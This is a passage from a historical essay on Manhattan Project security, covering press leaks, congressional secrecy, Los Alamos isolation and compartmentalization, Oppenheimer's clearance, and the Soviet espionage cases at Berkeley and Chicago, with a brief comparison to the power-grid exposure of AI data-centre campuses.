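This arrangement gave people an ordinary explanation for much of what they could see. They could read about the camp or a land dispute without learning about the reactors. The arrangement depended on editors all over the country following the request, including many who did not know what they were protecting.

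### Stories that got into print

In late 1943 a *Washington Post* columnist reported that the Truman Committee, Senator Harry Truman's investigation of war spending, was about to look into a "half-a-billion dollar" War Department project in Washington State. The column said the project was reportedly one of the largest ever built from scratch in the country. The Spokane *Spokesman-Review*, in the same state as Hanford, ran the article the same day, and news agencies then picked it up.

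At almost the same time, several Tennessee newspapers ran a story about the draft that quoted Brigadier General Thomas Frazier, head of the state's Selective Service, as saying that the Clinton Engineer Works was secretly producing "a weapon that possibly might be the one to end the war". Together, the two stories disclosed the scale and rough location of the western site and the eastern site's work on a possibly decisive weapon. The Office of Censorship acted quickly, and the newspapers and agencies withdrew both stories before they had circulated widely. The War Department then traced the sources of the leaks and tightened its precautions.

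Withdrawal could stop further copies from reaching readers, but people had already read some of the papers. The stories revealed that a large secret project existed, but they contained nothing about atoms, plutonium or uranium, so the most important part of the request was still met.

A network radio news programme came closer to the central secret when it discussed the possibilities of an atomic explosion, Groves recalled in a memoir passage reprinted in Isegoria's *Piecing together of bits of published information is a prime source*. Someone else had written the script, and the regular presenter, who was travelling, read it from a small affiliated station, where apparently nobody had checked it against the censorship rules. Groves judged this the most dangerous of the press breaches, but added that none of them seemed to have attracted any particular interest, as far as his people could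 find out.

His evidence was limited, because investigators might not have known what a foreign intelligence officer had clipped from a newspaper. Moscow also had better sources than the press, and censorship could not stop them. One was a spy code-named MAR, who is said to have moved to Hanford in October 1943.

### Congress and the cost of Hanford

A Senate investigation would have been difficult for the project because the need-to-know rule also applied to members of Congress. Hanford alone cost about $348 million to build, including Richland, so the District needed lawmakers to approve very large sums without an explanation.

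The project's leaders told a few members of Congress a great deal. On 18 February 1944 Stimson, Bush and General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, met Speaker Sam Rayburn and the House majority and minority leaders, John McCormack and Joseph Martin. Stimson described the project's history and cost, Bush explained the science and the likely power of a bomb, and Marshall described how it might help win the war. The three congressmen promised to handle the money in committee in a way that would not reveal its purpose.

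In June Stimson and Bush gave four senators the same briefing. Major General George Richards, the War Department's budget officer, joined them in place of Marshall, who was out of town. The senators were the two party leaders, Alben Barkley and Wallace White, and two senior members of the subcommittee that dealt with military spending, Elmer Thomas and Styles Bridges. They too promised to keep the secret. For the rest of the year most members of Congress accepted their leaders' assurance that the work was secret and necessary, although a few sent the War Department questions about rumours from the sites.

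In February 1945, Representative Albert Engel put more pressure on this arrangement by insisting on an inspection. Rayburn was away, so Stimson turned to John Taber, another member of the Appropriations Committee, for help keeping Engel from objecting on the House floor.

Engel's demand convinced Stimson and Groves that more members of Congress would soon ask for information. They planned guided visits to Oak Ridge for a few members of each house, with Hanford as an option. The two men went to Oak Ridge on 10 April to prepare for what Stimson called "future trouble with Congressmen". Roosevelt's death two days later delayed the House members' tour until May, when Taber went with Engel. A group of senators saw Hanford only after Japan had surrendered.

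The secrecy protected the project from public debate but weakened the normal check on spending. The tour reassured Engel and his colleagues, but Groves and Nichols guided it, so it was a poor test of whether the District had wasted money.

### A balloon on the power line

Hanford also depended on equipment that its guards did not control. Its electricity came from the Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency that distributed power from dams on the Columbia River. The reactors needed that power to pump cooling water through them. Designers believed that losing the water for even a few seconds might cause a disaster, so they placed steam-driven pumps in line with the electric ones. They also arranged the site's own power lines in a loop so that a fault at one plant would not shut down the others.

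In February 1945 Groves told the Military Policy Committee that the Army and Navy had recorded more than fifty incidents involving Japanese balloons on the Pacific Coast. Some of the balloons carried incendiary or fragmentation bombs. Nobody appears to have aimed them at Hanford. On 10 March a balloon struck a high-voltage line between the Grand Coulee and Bonneville generating stations, sending a surge of current into the connecting line that supplied the reactors. Safety devices automatically shut down all three reactors for a short time. The balloon's bombs did not explode, and the line suffered no serious damage.

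The automatic shutdown worked as it should, but the loop inside the site could not keep a disturbance in the outside grid from reaching every reactor at once. An unguided balloon briefly stopped plutonium production without crossing Hanford's guarded boundary. A saboteur who knew the power line's route could have attacked it deliberately, without a badge or any knowledge of what the site made. An AI campus that draws its electricity from a regional grid has the same weakness, however well it guards its own gates.

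## Los Alamos: a closed town with open discussion inside

At Oak Ridge and Hanford, the District could keep most workers ignorant of the product because jobs such as pouring concrete did not require understanding plutonium. The scientists at Los Alamos were designing the bomb itself and had to know how its parts affected one another. Groves and Oppenheimer therefore made an unusual bargain in which the Army would isolate Los Alamos more strictly than any other site, and in return the scientists inside could discuss nearly all of their work with each other.

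The laboratory took over a boys' boarding school on a steep-sided mesa about 20 miles from Santa Fe and 16 miles from the nearest town. According to the Manhattan District's history of the site, the surveyors who recommended it in November 1942 counted the mesa as an advantage because it made the entrance easy to control. Planners expected about a hundred scientists. The population was 5,675 by the end of 1944 and an estimated 8,200 in 1945. Officials took no census until April 1946 because the number of residents was secret.

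### Fences, guards and badges

One fence enclosed the whole community, and a second fence inside it enclosed the Technical Area, where the laboratories stood. The inner fence was 9½ feet of woven wire topped with two strands of barbed wire, and the outer one was similar. Around the Technical Area, 159 floodlights of 1,500 watts each lit the ground. Solid board fences hid the gun range at Anchor Ranch and another outlying site from view.

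Military police guarded two entrances to the reservation and three to the Technical Area. Their detachment began in April 1943 with seven officers and 196 enlisted men, and the Army later authorised more than twice that number. Groves had asked for men of "unquestioned loyalty" whom the Army would never send to Europe or Africa, where the Germans might capture and question them. He also thought it would help if many of them were used to horses.

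The inner fence had an alarm that alerted the sentry with a loudspeaker and a light when an intruder shook the wire. Strong winds also set it off, and the false alarms made the system more trouble than it was worth. The guards stopped using it after January 1945, and it came down in May, two months before the first bomb test. Residents also found gaps in the fence. Los Alamos National Laboratory quotes a man who enjoyed repeatedly going out through the gate and back in through a hole, until the sergeant on duty realised he had seen him leave several times but never return.

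Everyone on the site wore a badge and carried a pass, either for the project in general or for the Technical Area. According to the Nuclear Museum, senior scientists and engineers had white badges, and people with narrower jobs had red or blue ones. Each outlying test site belonged to a different group of scientists, and the guards there admitted only people whose name and badge number were on a visitor list.

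Checks on outside labour were looser. To keep materials and workers moving, the Army let construction contractors and some warehouse employees in Santa Fe sign passes for builders and delivery drivers. By March 1945 about 30 buses a day ran between the site and places up to 50 miles away, because the town had too little housing for the labourers, mechanics and maids it needed. Los Alamos was therefore much easier to enter than its isolation suggests, although these workers were not allowed in the laboratories unless their passes admitted them.

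### Restrictions on residents

Secrecy affected new staff before they reached the mesa. According to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*, the physicist Nicholas Metropolis received written instructions to find room 9 of an office building in Santa Fe. No door had that number, so he worked out which unmarked room it must be. The person inside sent him to another office in town, where Dorothy McKibbin, a local resident, met new arrivals and arranged their journey to the site.

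Each employee then heard a lecture from an intelligence officer, who explained that all information about the project was classified and that passing it on was a crime under the Espionage Act. Departing employees heard a similar lecture. The Intelligence and Security Office was small, with two military members in April 1943 and 35 soldiers and civilians in March 1945.

Until the autumn of 1944, residents could not travel outside a limited area or meet acquaintances from outside the project, except on laboratory business or in a personal emergency. Hawkins (1961), in *Manhattan District History, Project Y, the Los Alamos Project*, calls these the most irksome restrictions on the staff. Nobody liked the working definition of an emergency, and a small group thought the rules too lenient. David Hawkins, a philosopher from the University of California, handled security on the laboratory's behalf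 and wrote this history in 1946, so he was describing rules he had helped administer.

Even after the rules changed, residents could visit the surrounding country but not Santa Fe or Albuquerque, according to the Department of Energy. Army security men stationed in the nearby towns helped enforce the limits. Employees could not house their families in Santa Fe or any other town within 40 miles. This was hardest on the Special Engineer Detachment, the Army unit that placed drafted soldiers with technical training in the project's plants and laboratories. Married soldiers had no family quarters at Los Alamos, so they lived apart from their wives. In August 1944 the Army relaxed the travel rule to let them go home on furlough.

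Mail censorship at Los Alamos began after some residents claimed in 1943 that someone was secretly opening their letters. A few letters may have been opened by mistake. Oppenheimer could not assure residents that there was no secret censorship, so he complained to Groves's office. Groves ordered an investigation, which found none. By then many members of the laboratory preferred official censorship to continued suspicion, and Oppenheimer approved it. From December 1943, military censors in Santa Fe read all personal mail, with the residents' knowledge. Security staff also reviewed telegrams and teletype messages and listened to some long-distance telephone calls.

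Hawkins thought that censorship discouraged accidental leaks, but he did not claim that it would catch a spy. A resident who meant to pass on a secret had no reason to mail it. The censors spent some of their time on harmless oddities, such as the coded puzzles Richard Feynman liked to send his wife. Security officials questioned him about the puzzles and asked him to stop.

The project also hid who lived at Los Alamos. New Mexico agreed to issue driving licences and accept income-tax returns under numbers instead of names. Most residents could not vote in the 1944 presidential election because they lived on federal land, though the state still expected them to pay its income tax. Prominent scientists travelled under false names, some with armed guards. Oppenheimer was James Oberhelm, and the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who made several long visits from December 1943, was Nicholas Baker.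 Staff avoided using Bohr's real name even in classified documents. The laboratory ordered its supplies through an office in Los Angeles so that suppliers could not judge the nature or progress of the work from its purchases.

### The bargain between Groves and Oppenheimer

Groves first planned to run Los Alamos as a military laboratory with the scientists in uniform. Oppenheimer did not object much, but many of the people he was trying to recruit did, and Groves backed down for the time being. In the *Groves-Conant Letter to Oppenheimer* (25 February 1943), Groves and James Conant promised that the laboratory would be strictly civilian at first. In a second period, starting no earlier than January 1944, commissioned officers would do the dangerous work of developing the bomb. The civilian arrangement caused fewer problems than Groves and Conant had expected, so they never carried out the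 second part.

Many recruits had worked on other secret war projects and had come away convinced that restricting talk inside a laboratory did great harm. Oppenheimer needed physicists, chemists, metallurgists and engineers to solve problems together, many of which nobody could foresee. Groves needed some assurance that the secret would not get out. Hawkins writes that allowing freedom inside and imposing harsher restrictions on contact with the outside could satisfy both needs. These restrictions were one reason for choosing such a remote place. Isolation kept strangers away and limited the social and professional contacts through which the scientists might let information spread.

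The letter made Oppenheimer responsible for secrecy among the civilian staff and their families. The Army's commanding officer was responsible for preventing trespass and for the guards, who were to enforce whatever precautions Oppenheimer thought necessary. Hawkins saw this as a guarantee that the military would not control what scientists said to each other. It also meant that Groves could hold one person responsible if they talked too much.

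Wellerstein, in *Documents from Restricted Data*, describes a memo in which Oppenheimer looked for a middle course between the total exchange that most of the scientists wanted and Groves's compartmentalization. Under the rules he had set by June 1943, people could read a document if it would help them work more effectively or protect the secret more easily. Group leaders could grant access to particular pieces of information, and division leaders could recommend a cleared person for general access. The library kept a list of who could see what. Nobody regulated conversation, although Oppenheimer's administration urged people to think before they spoke.

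Every Tuesday night, the staff met for a colloquium on the laboratory's problems and progress. Anyone who attended regularly could form a generally complete and accurate picture of the work. Hawkins concedes that, of all the laboratory's channels of communication, the colloquium appeared to be the greatest security hazard and was the hardest to justify on narrow technical grounds, because the groups and divisions had their own meetings and reports. He thought it was valuable because it kept up a sense of common effort.

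Groves complained that people there discussed too much of the overall project. Oppenheimer answered that the discussion was good for morale, and they agreed to admit staff members to it but not others, such as technicians. A staff member was someone with a scientific degree or equivalent training who could be expected to contribute to the discussion or learn from it. Speakers avoided subjects of little scientific interest but great military value, and sometimes left out the numbers.

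Excluding technicians meant that fewer people heard the whole story, but those who still heard it were the people best able to understand and explain it. They included Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, physicists who were spying for the Soviet Union. Neither the fences nor the rule about technicians could stop a staff scientist from learning the design legitimately.

The scientists could also be careless. According to the Department of Energy, night patrols in the laboratory confiscated about thirty unsecured documents a week, often because someone had forgotten to lock them away. This count includes only what the guards found at night, and does not show whether anyone had read the papers without permission. Oppenheimer also feared that repeated lapses would give the Army grounds to take over security inside the laboratory. A committee of Hawkins and two of the laboratory's scientists met with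 the intelligence officer to deal with unattended papers and similar problems.

### What Chicago and Los Alamos could exchange

Los Alamos scientists could talk freely only inside the laboratory. The Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago was studying plutonium, and Los Alamos needed its results to make a plutonium bomb. Groves, Compton and Oppenheimer met in June 1943 to settle what the two laboratories could exchange, and agreed that information should pass between them only if it would benefit the work at both. According to the National Counterintelligence Center, they said they aimed to keep the exchange as rapid and effective as possible.

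Under the agreement, designated representatives could write to each other, send formal reports, or meet when the Los Alamos representatives visited Chicago. They could discuss the chemistry, metallurgy and some nuclear properties of uranium, plutonium and other materials, and when experimental amounts of uranium-235 and plutonium would be needed or available. They could not compare the dates when Los Alamos would need production amounts with the plants' delivery dates. Three people at Los Alamos could receive the estimates for large-scale production. Anyone else who had to go to Chicago, or who had to discuss something outside the agreement, needed special permission from Groves's office.

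The rules on sharing production dates caused the most trouble, because the bomb had to be ready when there was enough metal to fill it. The estimates Los Alamos received during the summer of 1943 were vague, incomplete and contradictory. The Governing Board, a committee of Oppenheimer and his senior colleagues, complained that it could not draw up a sensible schedule and that unnecessary delays were certain to follow. It asked for a permanent representative at Oak Ridge, but in November Groves's side agreed only to let Oppenheimer visit the plants there. The situation improved somewhat in the spring of 1944, when material started arriving and the staff could see for themselves what was coming.

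Richard Tolman, the physicist who advised Groves, had already warned in June that the regulations might not be liberal enough. In the weeks after they took effect, Oppenheimer and the physicist Edward Teller were dissatisfied with the channels to other sites. These objections are hard to attribute to dislike of the Army, since Tolman worked for Groves and Oppenheimer had helped write the rules.

Los Alamos also needed information on guns, explosives and armour from military bodies that did not know it existed. To get it, staff used disguised addresses, a telephone number in Denver and identity cards from the National Defense Research Committee, and Tolman's office obtained reports for them. Most of the Army officers who ran the post did not know what the laboratory was doing either, and Hawkins blames part of the early friction between soldiers and scientists on this.

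### What compartmentalization cost

Szilard's estimate of an eighteen-month delay is the only figure in the dispute over compartmentalization, and the National Counterintelligence Center quotes it from his testimony without a supporting calculation. By September 1942 Groves was already choosing land in Tennessee for plants to make uranium-235 in bomb quantities, so the failure to see that this was possible must have come earlier, when civilian bodies ran the work under their own secrecy rules. His estimate is therefore weak evidence about the stricter system Groves introduced, and no evidence about Los Alamos, which opened in 1943.

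Szilard may have meant that the bomb itself could have been ready eighteen months sooner. In that case the government would have had to choose the Tennessee site in about March 1941, nine months before the United States entered the war. Better communication might have made the scientific case sooner, but officials would still have had to spend vast sums on the project in peacetime. Szilard weakened his argument on another occasion by saying that compartmentalization had not been very successful, because important matters gradually leaked through anyway. Such leaks would have shortened any delay it caused.

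Edward Condon, a physicist from the Westinghouse laboratories, came to help Oppenheimer run Los Alamos but resigned over the policy after about a month, on 26 April 1943, according to *Here's your damned organization chart*. He told Oppenheimer that the policy depressed him and was like working with "three hands tied behind your back". He believed that it would cut the laboratory off from the other sites it had to work with.

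Condon was making a prediction, since he left before the June agreement, when the offices had only just moved up from Santa Fe and much of the laboratory was unfinished. Hawkins adds that Condon had never fully decided to stay. His resignation shows that the policy helped drive away an able administrator, and the Governing Board's complaint a few months later partly supports his prediction. We can't tell from either how much time the laboratory lost.

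Arthur Compton raised the same concern in December 1942, when he suggested freeing more responsible people from the restrictions because poor exchange of information was delaying the solution of bomb problems. British officials who arrived in late 1942 thought the restrictions already went too far for efficient work, and were surprised that Groves planned to tighten them. They had a stake in this, because the Americans were using the policy as an excuse to withhold information from them.

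Franck's "stiff price" is a more careful judgement, and more credible than an outright opponent's, because he also accepted that the Army had to be strict. But he did not say how much time the project had lost or whose talent it had wasted. According to the National Counterintelligence Center, most people on the project had accepted the policy as a fact of life by early 1944, so wartime protests may also understate the harm it did.

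Groves claimed the opposite, that compartmentalization greatly improved efficiency by keeping people to their own tasks. He gave no figures either. The claim is plausible for a calutron operator, who gained nothing from knowing about Hanford. It is much less convincing for the scientists at Los Alamos, where Groves himself allowed a looser system and the staff designed two kinds of bomb in little more than two years.

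Hawkins describes two cases in which a broader view helped. When Bohr arrived at the end of 1943, the physicists were so busy with many small production problems that they had neglected the study of fission itself and could not reliably predict some important effects. Bohr's questions led to new experiments that cleared up much of the uncertainty. Geoffrey Taylor, a British expert on fluid motion, showed the nuclear physicists that the boundary between two materials becomes unstable when the lighter one pushes the heavier one. This principle affected the design of the plutonium bomb, in which explosives squeezed a metal core. Both men could help because they were allowed to see the problem as a whole. These cases do not prove that open discussion always saves time, since no second laboratory attempted the same task under Groves's normal rules. Hawkins also had reason to defend a system he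 had helped run.

### Clearing Oppenheimer

Clearance was slow, especially in the first months, and investigators could not fully check the backgrounds of many people Los Alamos needed. In 1943 the laboratory began to let members vouch for the loyalty and good faith of colleagues. According to minutes published by the National Security Archive, the Military Policy Committee was told that this was because many essential people "could not be properly cleared". Hawkins dates the plan's approval to September, although the minutes appear to be from August. Vouching was quick, but a spy who had kept his politics to himself could get a colleague's endorsement as easily as anyone else.

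Groves had to make the most important of these decisions himself. Oppenheimer was running Los Alamos on an interim clearance when Pash, the Army's West Coast counterintelligence chief, investigated suspected Soviet espionage at the Radiation Laboratory in Berkeley. Several suspects were, or were thought to be, friends or associates of Oppenheimer, so he came under suspicion too.

Pash sent in his report on 29 June, the same day President Roosevelt signed a letter thanking the Los Alamos scientists for taking on dangerous work at personal sacrifice. Oppenheimer read the letter aloud at a colloquium early in July. By then he had been responsible for secrecy among the laboratory's civilians for four months and had just helped to settle what Los Alamos could learn from Chicago, and the Army was asking whether he was himself a danger.

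The report did not persuade Groves to remove Oppenheimer. Groves made a quick visit to Los Alamos, where he presumably discussed the matter with Oppenheimer, and on 15 July directed that Oppenheimer be cleared. His written order followed from Washington a few days later. Pash himself had preferred to keep Oppenheimer after a stern talk, expecting him to cooperate to protect his reputation and the honour he would win if the bomb worked. Pash's plan for bodyguards went ahead in some form, since CIC agents accompanied Oppenheimer almost continuously.

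If Oppenheimer had been dismissed, the laboratory would have lost its leader, and he would still have known its secrets. He had worked on the bomb since late 1941 and had led the group studying its design since the summer of 1942. Groves later said he cleared Oppenheimer because he thought that he was fundamentally loyal in spite of the record and that the project needed him. The second reason carried great weight, since Groves admitted that an agency concerned only with security would have refused the clearance. He kept Oppenheimer in charge even after learning, later in 1943, that Oppenheimer had been withholding a friend's name from investigators.

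## Berkeley and Chicago: the espionage that was caught

The friend whose name Oppenheimer had kept from investigators taught at the University of California in Berkeley, where the FBI and the Army had known of Soviet espionage since February 1943. The Radiation Laboratory there and the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago were in cities, so the District could not isolate them as it had isolated Los Alamos, and their scientists could socialize with anyone they liked. The main cases of Soviet spying that investigators uncovered during the war came from these two laboratories.

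### The microphones in Steve Nelson's house

The National Counterintelligence Center traces the Berkeley leak to October 1942, when a leading West Coast Communist advised a party member at the Radiation Laboratory to keep his job so he could learn about the secret work. This employee and several others passed what they learned to party members, who promptly took it to the Soviet vice consul in San Francisco.

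The evidence against Joseph Weinberg, the best-known suspect, came from an FBI bug in the home of Steve Nelson, a Communist Party organiser. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Steve Nelson*, Nelson had been a Communist since 1925 and became chairman of the party's San Francisco branch in 1942. He befriended Berkeley physicists with Communist leanings, and in March 1943 he met with Weinberg, who was one of them. In the museum's *John Earl Haynes’s Interview* (2017), Haynes, a historian of Soviet espionage, says that Weinberg described his work, handed over some notes and offered to help the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer had urged his Communist students to drop their ties with the party, but Weinberg, one of his former graduate students, had ignored him.

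In early April agents learned that Vassily Zubilin, second secretary of the Soviet embassy in Washington, had given Nelson, a West Coast Communist leader, money for espionage. Army agents soon identified the employees they believed were spying. The laboratory discharged them, and the Army drafted those it could and gave them harmless assignments where officers could watch them. Weinberg went back to teaching and took over Oppenheimer's classes while Oppenheimer was at Los Alamos.

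Nobody stood trial for espionage. According to an FBI file quoted in the online notes to chapter ten of *Brotherhood of the Bomb*, a history of the Berkeley physicists, Nelson and Weinberg were not prosecuted "apparently because the only information obtained" came from surveillance of Nelson's home. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History adds that the surveillance was illegal, so prosecutors could not have brought charges on the recording alone.

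Haynes gives a more general reason in his interview. Counterintelligence officers mainly want to stop the loss of secrets, so they remove a suspect as soon as they have serious suspicions, without waiting for enough evidence to convict. The draft suited this purpose because the Army needed no proof to call a man up and could then decide where he lived and what he worked on.

A physicist discharged from the project kept what he had learned and could go on seeing the same people. Haynes says that Soviet officers in New York later reported to Moscow that Weinberg thought it pointless to approach Oppenheimer, who had become hostile to their cause. If so, Weinberg was still giving Soviet intelligence useful advice after he had lost access to the project.

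### The Chevalier affair

The Berkeley investigation had just ended when Oppenheimer came forward with a new allegation. The National Counterintelligence Center credits the CIC Detachment with breaking the first espionage chain, but the Army did not form that unit until December 1943. Most of the credit belongs to the FBI and to the Army's West Coast agents under Boris Pash, who had questioned Oppenheimer's loyalty in June.

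In late August Oppenheimer visited Berkeley and told Pash that a close friend on the university staff had been passing data from certain Radiation Laboratory employees to Soviet representatives. An official of the Federation of Architects, Engineers, Chemists and Technicians, a union trying to organise the laboratory's staff, had recruited the friend. Oppenheimer refused to name him because he was sure the man had stopped, so Pash had no direct way to find the employees.

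Groves then met Oppenheimer and ordered him to give the name. Oppenheimer named Haakon Chevalier, a professor of Romance languages. The university soon dismissed Chevalier, and he left Berkeley.

Oppenheimer changed his story over time. In the version Haynes told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Chevalier urged Oppenheimer himself to meet a Communist engineer who would arrange to send information to the Soviets, and Oppenheimer refused. That version involves one failed approach and no leak, which is much less serious than what Oppenheimer described to Pash. The National Counterintelligence Center considers it very unlikely that Chevalier passed on any classified information, which fits this version better. Haynes says the changing story was one of the reasons Oppenheimer later lost his clearance.

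Soviet officers kept trying to reach Oppenheimer until 1945, and as far as Haynes knows, Oppenheimer rebuffed them all. On that evidence, Groves was right to keep him. But Groves had to directly order Oppenheimer, who was responsible for secrecy among the civilians at Los Alamos, to give him the name.

### Martin Kamen's meal with a Soviet diplomat

The next Berkeley case, in 1944, concerned Martin Kamen, a chemist on the project and a friend of Ernest Lawrence, who headed the Radiation Laboratory. Kamen was not a Communist, but Haynes describes him as very sympathetic. Soviet intelligence officers at the San Francisco consulate cultivated him, and one of them, Grigory Kheifets, who was officially a diplomat, met him for lunch.

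The FBI and Army counterintelligence were each following Kamen without knowing that the other was too. According to Haynes, the two teams tried to enter the restaurant at the same moment, recognised each other and took opposite sides of the room. The laboratory dismissed Kamen soon afterwards.

The government's accounts do not name Kamen, but the place, date and dismissal match his case. The National Counterintelligence Center writes that a key scientist told Soviet officials about the pile process (the way reactors make plutonium), certain chemical data and the British scientists who had recently arrived. The Department of Energy's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* (1995) describes a scientist whom investigators "caught passing information to the Soviet Union". Kamen later testified that he thought Kheifets was just a diplomat and that they had talked about advances in nuclear medicine,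 which had nothing to do with the bomb. Haynes commented, "For all we know, that's true."

The Center's list of subjects is specific, and with two teams in the room an agent may have overheard part of the conversation, but the Center does not explain how anyone knew what Kamen had said. *Soviet Atomic Espionage*, a 1951 report by the staff of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, lists the case under "Charges not proven in a court of law", separately from proven cases such as that of Klaus Fuchs. Both sides agree that Kamen met a Soviet official and lost his job for it. The claim that he gave away secrets is still an allegation, and the two government histories are wrong to present it as settled.

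The District's officers could not tell whether Kamen would go on to spy, and they removed him because he had met a Soviet official. If Kamen was telling the truth, the project lost a skilled chemist for nothing. As far as the Center knows, Soviet officials made no further attempts to get information from Berkeley.

### Clarence Hiskey and Arthur Adams

Investigators uncovered a more damaging case at Chicago, and the evidence for it is much stronger. *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy* (Klehr and Haynes, 2023) reconstructs it from FBI files and Russian archives. Clarence Hiskey, a chemist at the Metallurgical Laboratory, spied for the GRU, the Soviet military intelligence service. His handler, GRU officer Arthur Adams, met him and collected his material.

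In 1941, before the project hired Hiskey, a former teacher reported to the FBI that he was a brilliant chemist and a Communist. Army investigators later interviewed his old professors, one of whom called him "an out-and-out Red". He still got a job on sensitive research at Columbia University in New York, where the Nobel laureate Harold Urey warned him at least once to stop discussing his work with unauthorized people.

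By then he was discussing it with others too. Over dinner in March 1942, Hiskey told Zalmond Franklin about a powerful radioactive bomb and said he hoped Soviet officials knew of it. Franklin was a friend from university who worked as a courier for the Soviet civilian intelligence service, later the KGB. The service spent a long time trying to recruit Hiskey and could not understand why such a committed Communist kept refusing, because the GRU had already recruited him and had not told its rival.

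Adams was a Soviet engineer who had entered the United States from Canada in 1938 with false papers. A man claiming to be Adams's uncle had sworn before a Canadian notary, who was secretly a Communist, that Adams was born in Toronto. In New York, Adams was treasurer of a tool-design company that appears never to have done any business. He held no consulate or embassy post, so watching Soviet officials would not by itself have exposed him.

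Accounts differ on how investigators connected Hiskey to Adams. Haynes said in 2017 that the FBI was following Adams, whom it knew to be a GRU officer, when it saw him meet Hiskey. The National Counterintelligence Center also credits the FBI, and dates the discovery to April 1944. Klehr and Haynes write that the Army began to worry about Hiskey in 1944, after a tip that he was a Communist, and that agents watching him saw him meet a man they later identified as Adams. They say the FBI had not known of Adams until that year. Their later account is probably the better one, because it is more detailed and draws on the FBI's files. By that account, the Army was acting on much the same information about Hiskey that the FBI had received three years earlier.

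Agents secretly entered Adams's hotel room in New York and found books on atomic theory and notes that suggested he knew about the project. The Army then used Hiskey's reserve commission to call him to active duty. The next day Hiskey met Adams in Chicago and flew to Cleveland on a ticket that Adams had reserved. On the plane he told the passenger beside him, an undercover Army investigator, that capitalism had to go and that "some people will lose their heads to accomplish it". In Ohio Hiskey arranged for another chemist on the project, John Chapin, to meet Adams later.

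The Army sent Hiskey to a base in Canada near the Arctic Circle. On the way, another investigator searched his luggage and found seven pages of top-secret notes that outlined the whole project. The laboratory had told Hiskey to hand in all such notes when he left. The Army quietly confiscated the luggage, and Hiskey never reported it missing. In a letter to his girlfriend, he mentioned a planned meeting in Nome, Alaska, that had fallen through, and investigators suspected the meeting was with another Soviet agent. He spent the later part of the war in Hawaii, working on flame-throwers.

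These measures came too late to protect much of what Hiskey knew. On 13 June 1944 Moscow received a letter from Adams that described a bomb made with uranium or plutonium and named Fermi and Oppenheimer among the project's leaders. With it came about 1,000 pages on film and samples of uranium and beryllium. In August the head of the GRU sent another 3,869 pages from Adams to one of the officials in charge of the Soviet bomb project. Adams called his source "a highly qualified specialist" and did not name him. Klehr and Haynes say it is still unclear exactly what information Hiskey supplied, so some of those pages may have come from others.

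The FBI took over the surveillance of Adams in late August. Its agents saw him meet Chapin in September, when one of the men passed the other a small object. Chapin later said it was a key he had given Hiskey as a means of identification. In October agents broke into Adams's room again and opened a locked briefcase in a locked closet. It held notes on the K-25 uranium plant at Oak Ridge and on sources of raw materials. A month later they watched Adams put a heavy suitcase into a car, but no one stopped the car. It was registered to Pavel Mikhailov, the acting Soviet consul, who also ran the GRU's American operations.

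The Army did not want Adams to leave the country with what he knew, but it also did not want to try him, because a prosecution "would bring the project out into the open". Officials also worried about relations with a wartime ally and about a case built on illegal searches. They prepared charges over his immigration and draft papers to use only if he tried to leave. In February 1945 he evaded surveillance by jumping into a taxi. Agents found him on a train and trailed him to Oregon, where he realised he was being followed and turned back to New York.

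On 4 December 1945 the *New York Journal-American* published a story about him under a thinly disguised name, and he later escaped to the Soviet Union. Hiskey refused to answer questions, and the espionage case against him collapsed. By 1951, according to *Time*, Hiskey and Nelson were under indictment, but only for contempt of Congress.

### How investigators watched suspects

In 1943, when suspected espionage cases seemed to be increasing, Groves placed undercover agents inside the project. They set up listening posts and went through the personnel records of people under suspicion. CIC agents had posts in Chicago and Berkeley before the Army formed the CIC Detachment, according to *CIC Detachment Activates for Manhattan Project (18 DEC 1943)*, a history of the unit from the military news service DVIDS.

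Other agents took on false roles outside the laboratories. The District History, in the passage quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, explains that they did this to learn enough about a suspect to judge him properly. An agent posing as a hotel clerk could see who called on a guest, and one posing as a bell captain had good reason to handle luggage. Agents posing as electricians or painters could enter a building without arousing much suspicion. The National Counterintelligence Center also lists tourists among the disguises. The investigator who sat beside Hiskey on the plane used the same method for a few hours.

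Each of the Berkeley and Chicago cases began with a person whom investigators already had reason to watch, or with a report from one. The FBI overheard Weinberg because it had bugged Nelson. Kamen was under surveillance when he went to lunch with a Soviet official. Hiskey had a long record as a Communist, and Oppenheimer, who reported Chevalier, had been under investigation for months. The accounts of these cases don't describe any undercover employee noticing a theft inside a laboratory.

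Watching Communists and Soviet officials therefore worked against scientists who openly approached either group, but was much weaker against a spy with no known party connections who met an unknown courier. Haynes says that the Soviet civilian intelligence service long avoided recruiting American Communists as sources because it expected the FBI to look at them first, and relaxed this rule only in the early 1940s.

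Much of what the secret searches and microphones revealed was useless in court. This mattered little while the District could solve the problem by transferring a suspect, but after the war the government wanted convictions and found that it could charge people only with offences such as contempt or perjury.

### The District's own count and verdict

The District History's totals add up to about 2,800 cases, if its categories do not overlap. More than half were leaks, and only about 100 were suspected espionage. The *New York Times* article reproduced in *Espionage Threatened the Manhattan Project, Declassified Report Says* (Batvinis, 2014) reported suspected cases as 100 "confirmed cases of espionage" and 200 "acts of sabotage".

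Most of the leaks were loose talk. Gizmodo describes one case from the history: at a dinner party in March 1945, a naval lieutenant wondered aloud when "we would use the atomic bomb". Security officers usually reprimanded employees who talked, explained how the Espionage Act might apply and warned them not to do it again. The Federation of American Scientists reports that officers also took corrective action in more than 1,200 cases where people broke the rules for handling classified material. The leak count starts in September 1943, so it leaves out the first Berkeley investigation.

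The history's mistaken claim that prompt action had prevented any substantial loss of information is easier to excuse if it was written early. The Federation of American Scientists says that officials wrote the history in 1944, while the *Times* dates the security report to December 1945. The Manhattan District history's web page says that Groves commissioned the work in late 1944. The security report describes a dinner party in March 1945, so it cannot have been finished in 1944, and the *Times* date is much more likely.

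By December 1945 the writers had good reason to doubt their conclusion. The Army had found an outline of the whole project in Hiskey's luggage, and the FBI had found notes on K-25 in Adams's briefcase. According to the National Counterintelligence Center, the Soviet agent at Chicago had already sent considerable technical information to the consulate in New York by the time the FBI learned of him. The District did not know how many thousands of pages had reached Moscow, but it knew Adams had been collecting material and had contacts at the consulate.

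That autumn Igor Gouzenko, a Soviet cipher clerk, had also defected in Ottawa with papers that exposed a wider spy ring. One member was Allan Nunn May, a British physicist on the Canadian part of the project, who confessed to sending Moscow a report on atomic energy. According to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, May visited the Metallurgical Laboratory three times during the war and met Groves on one of those visits.

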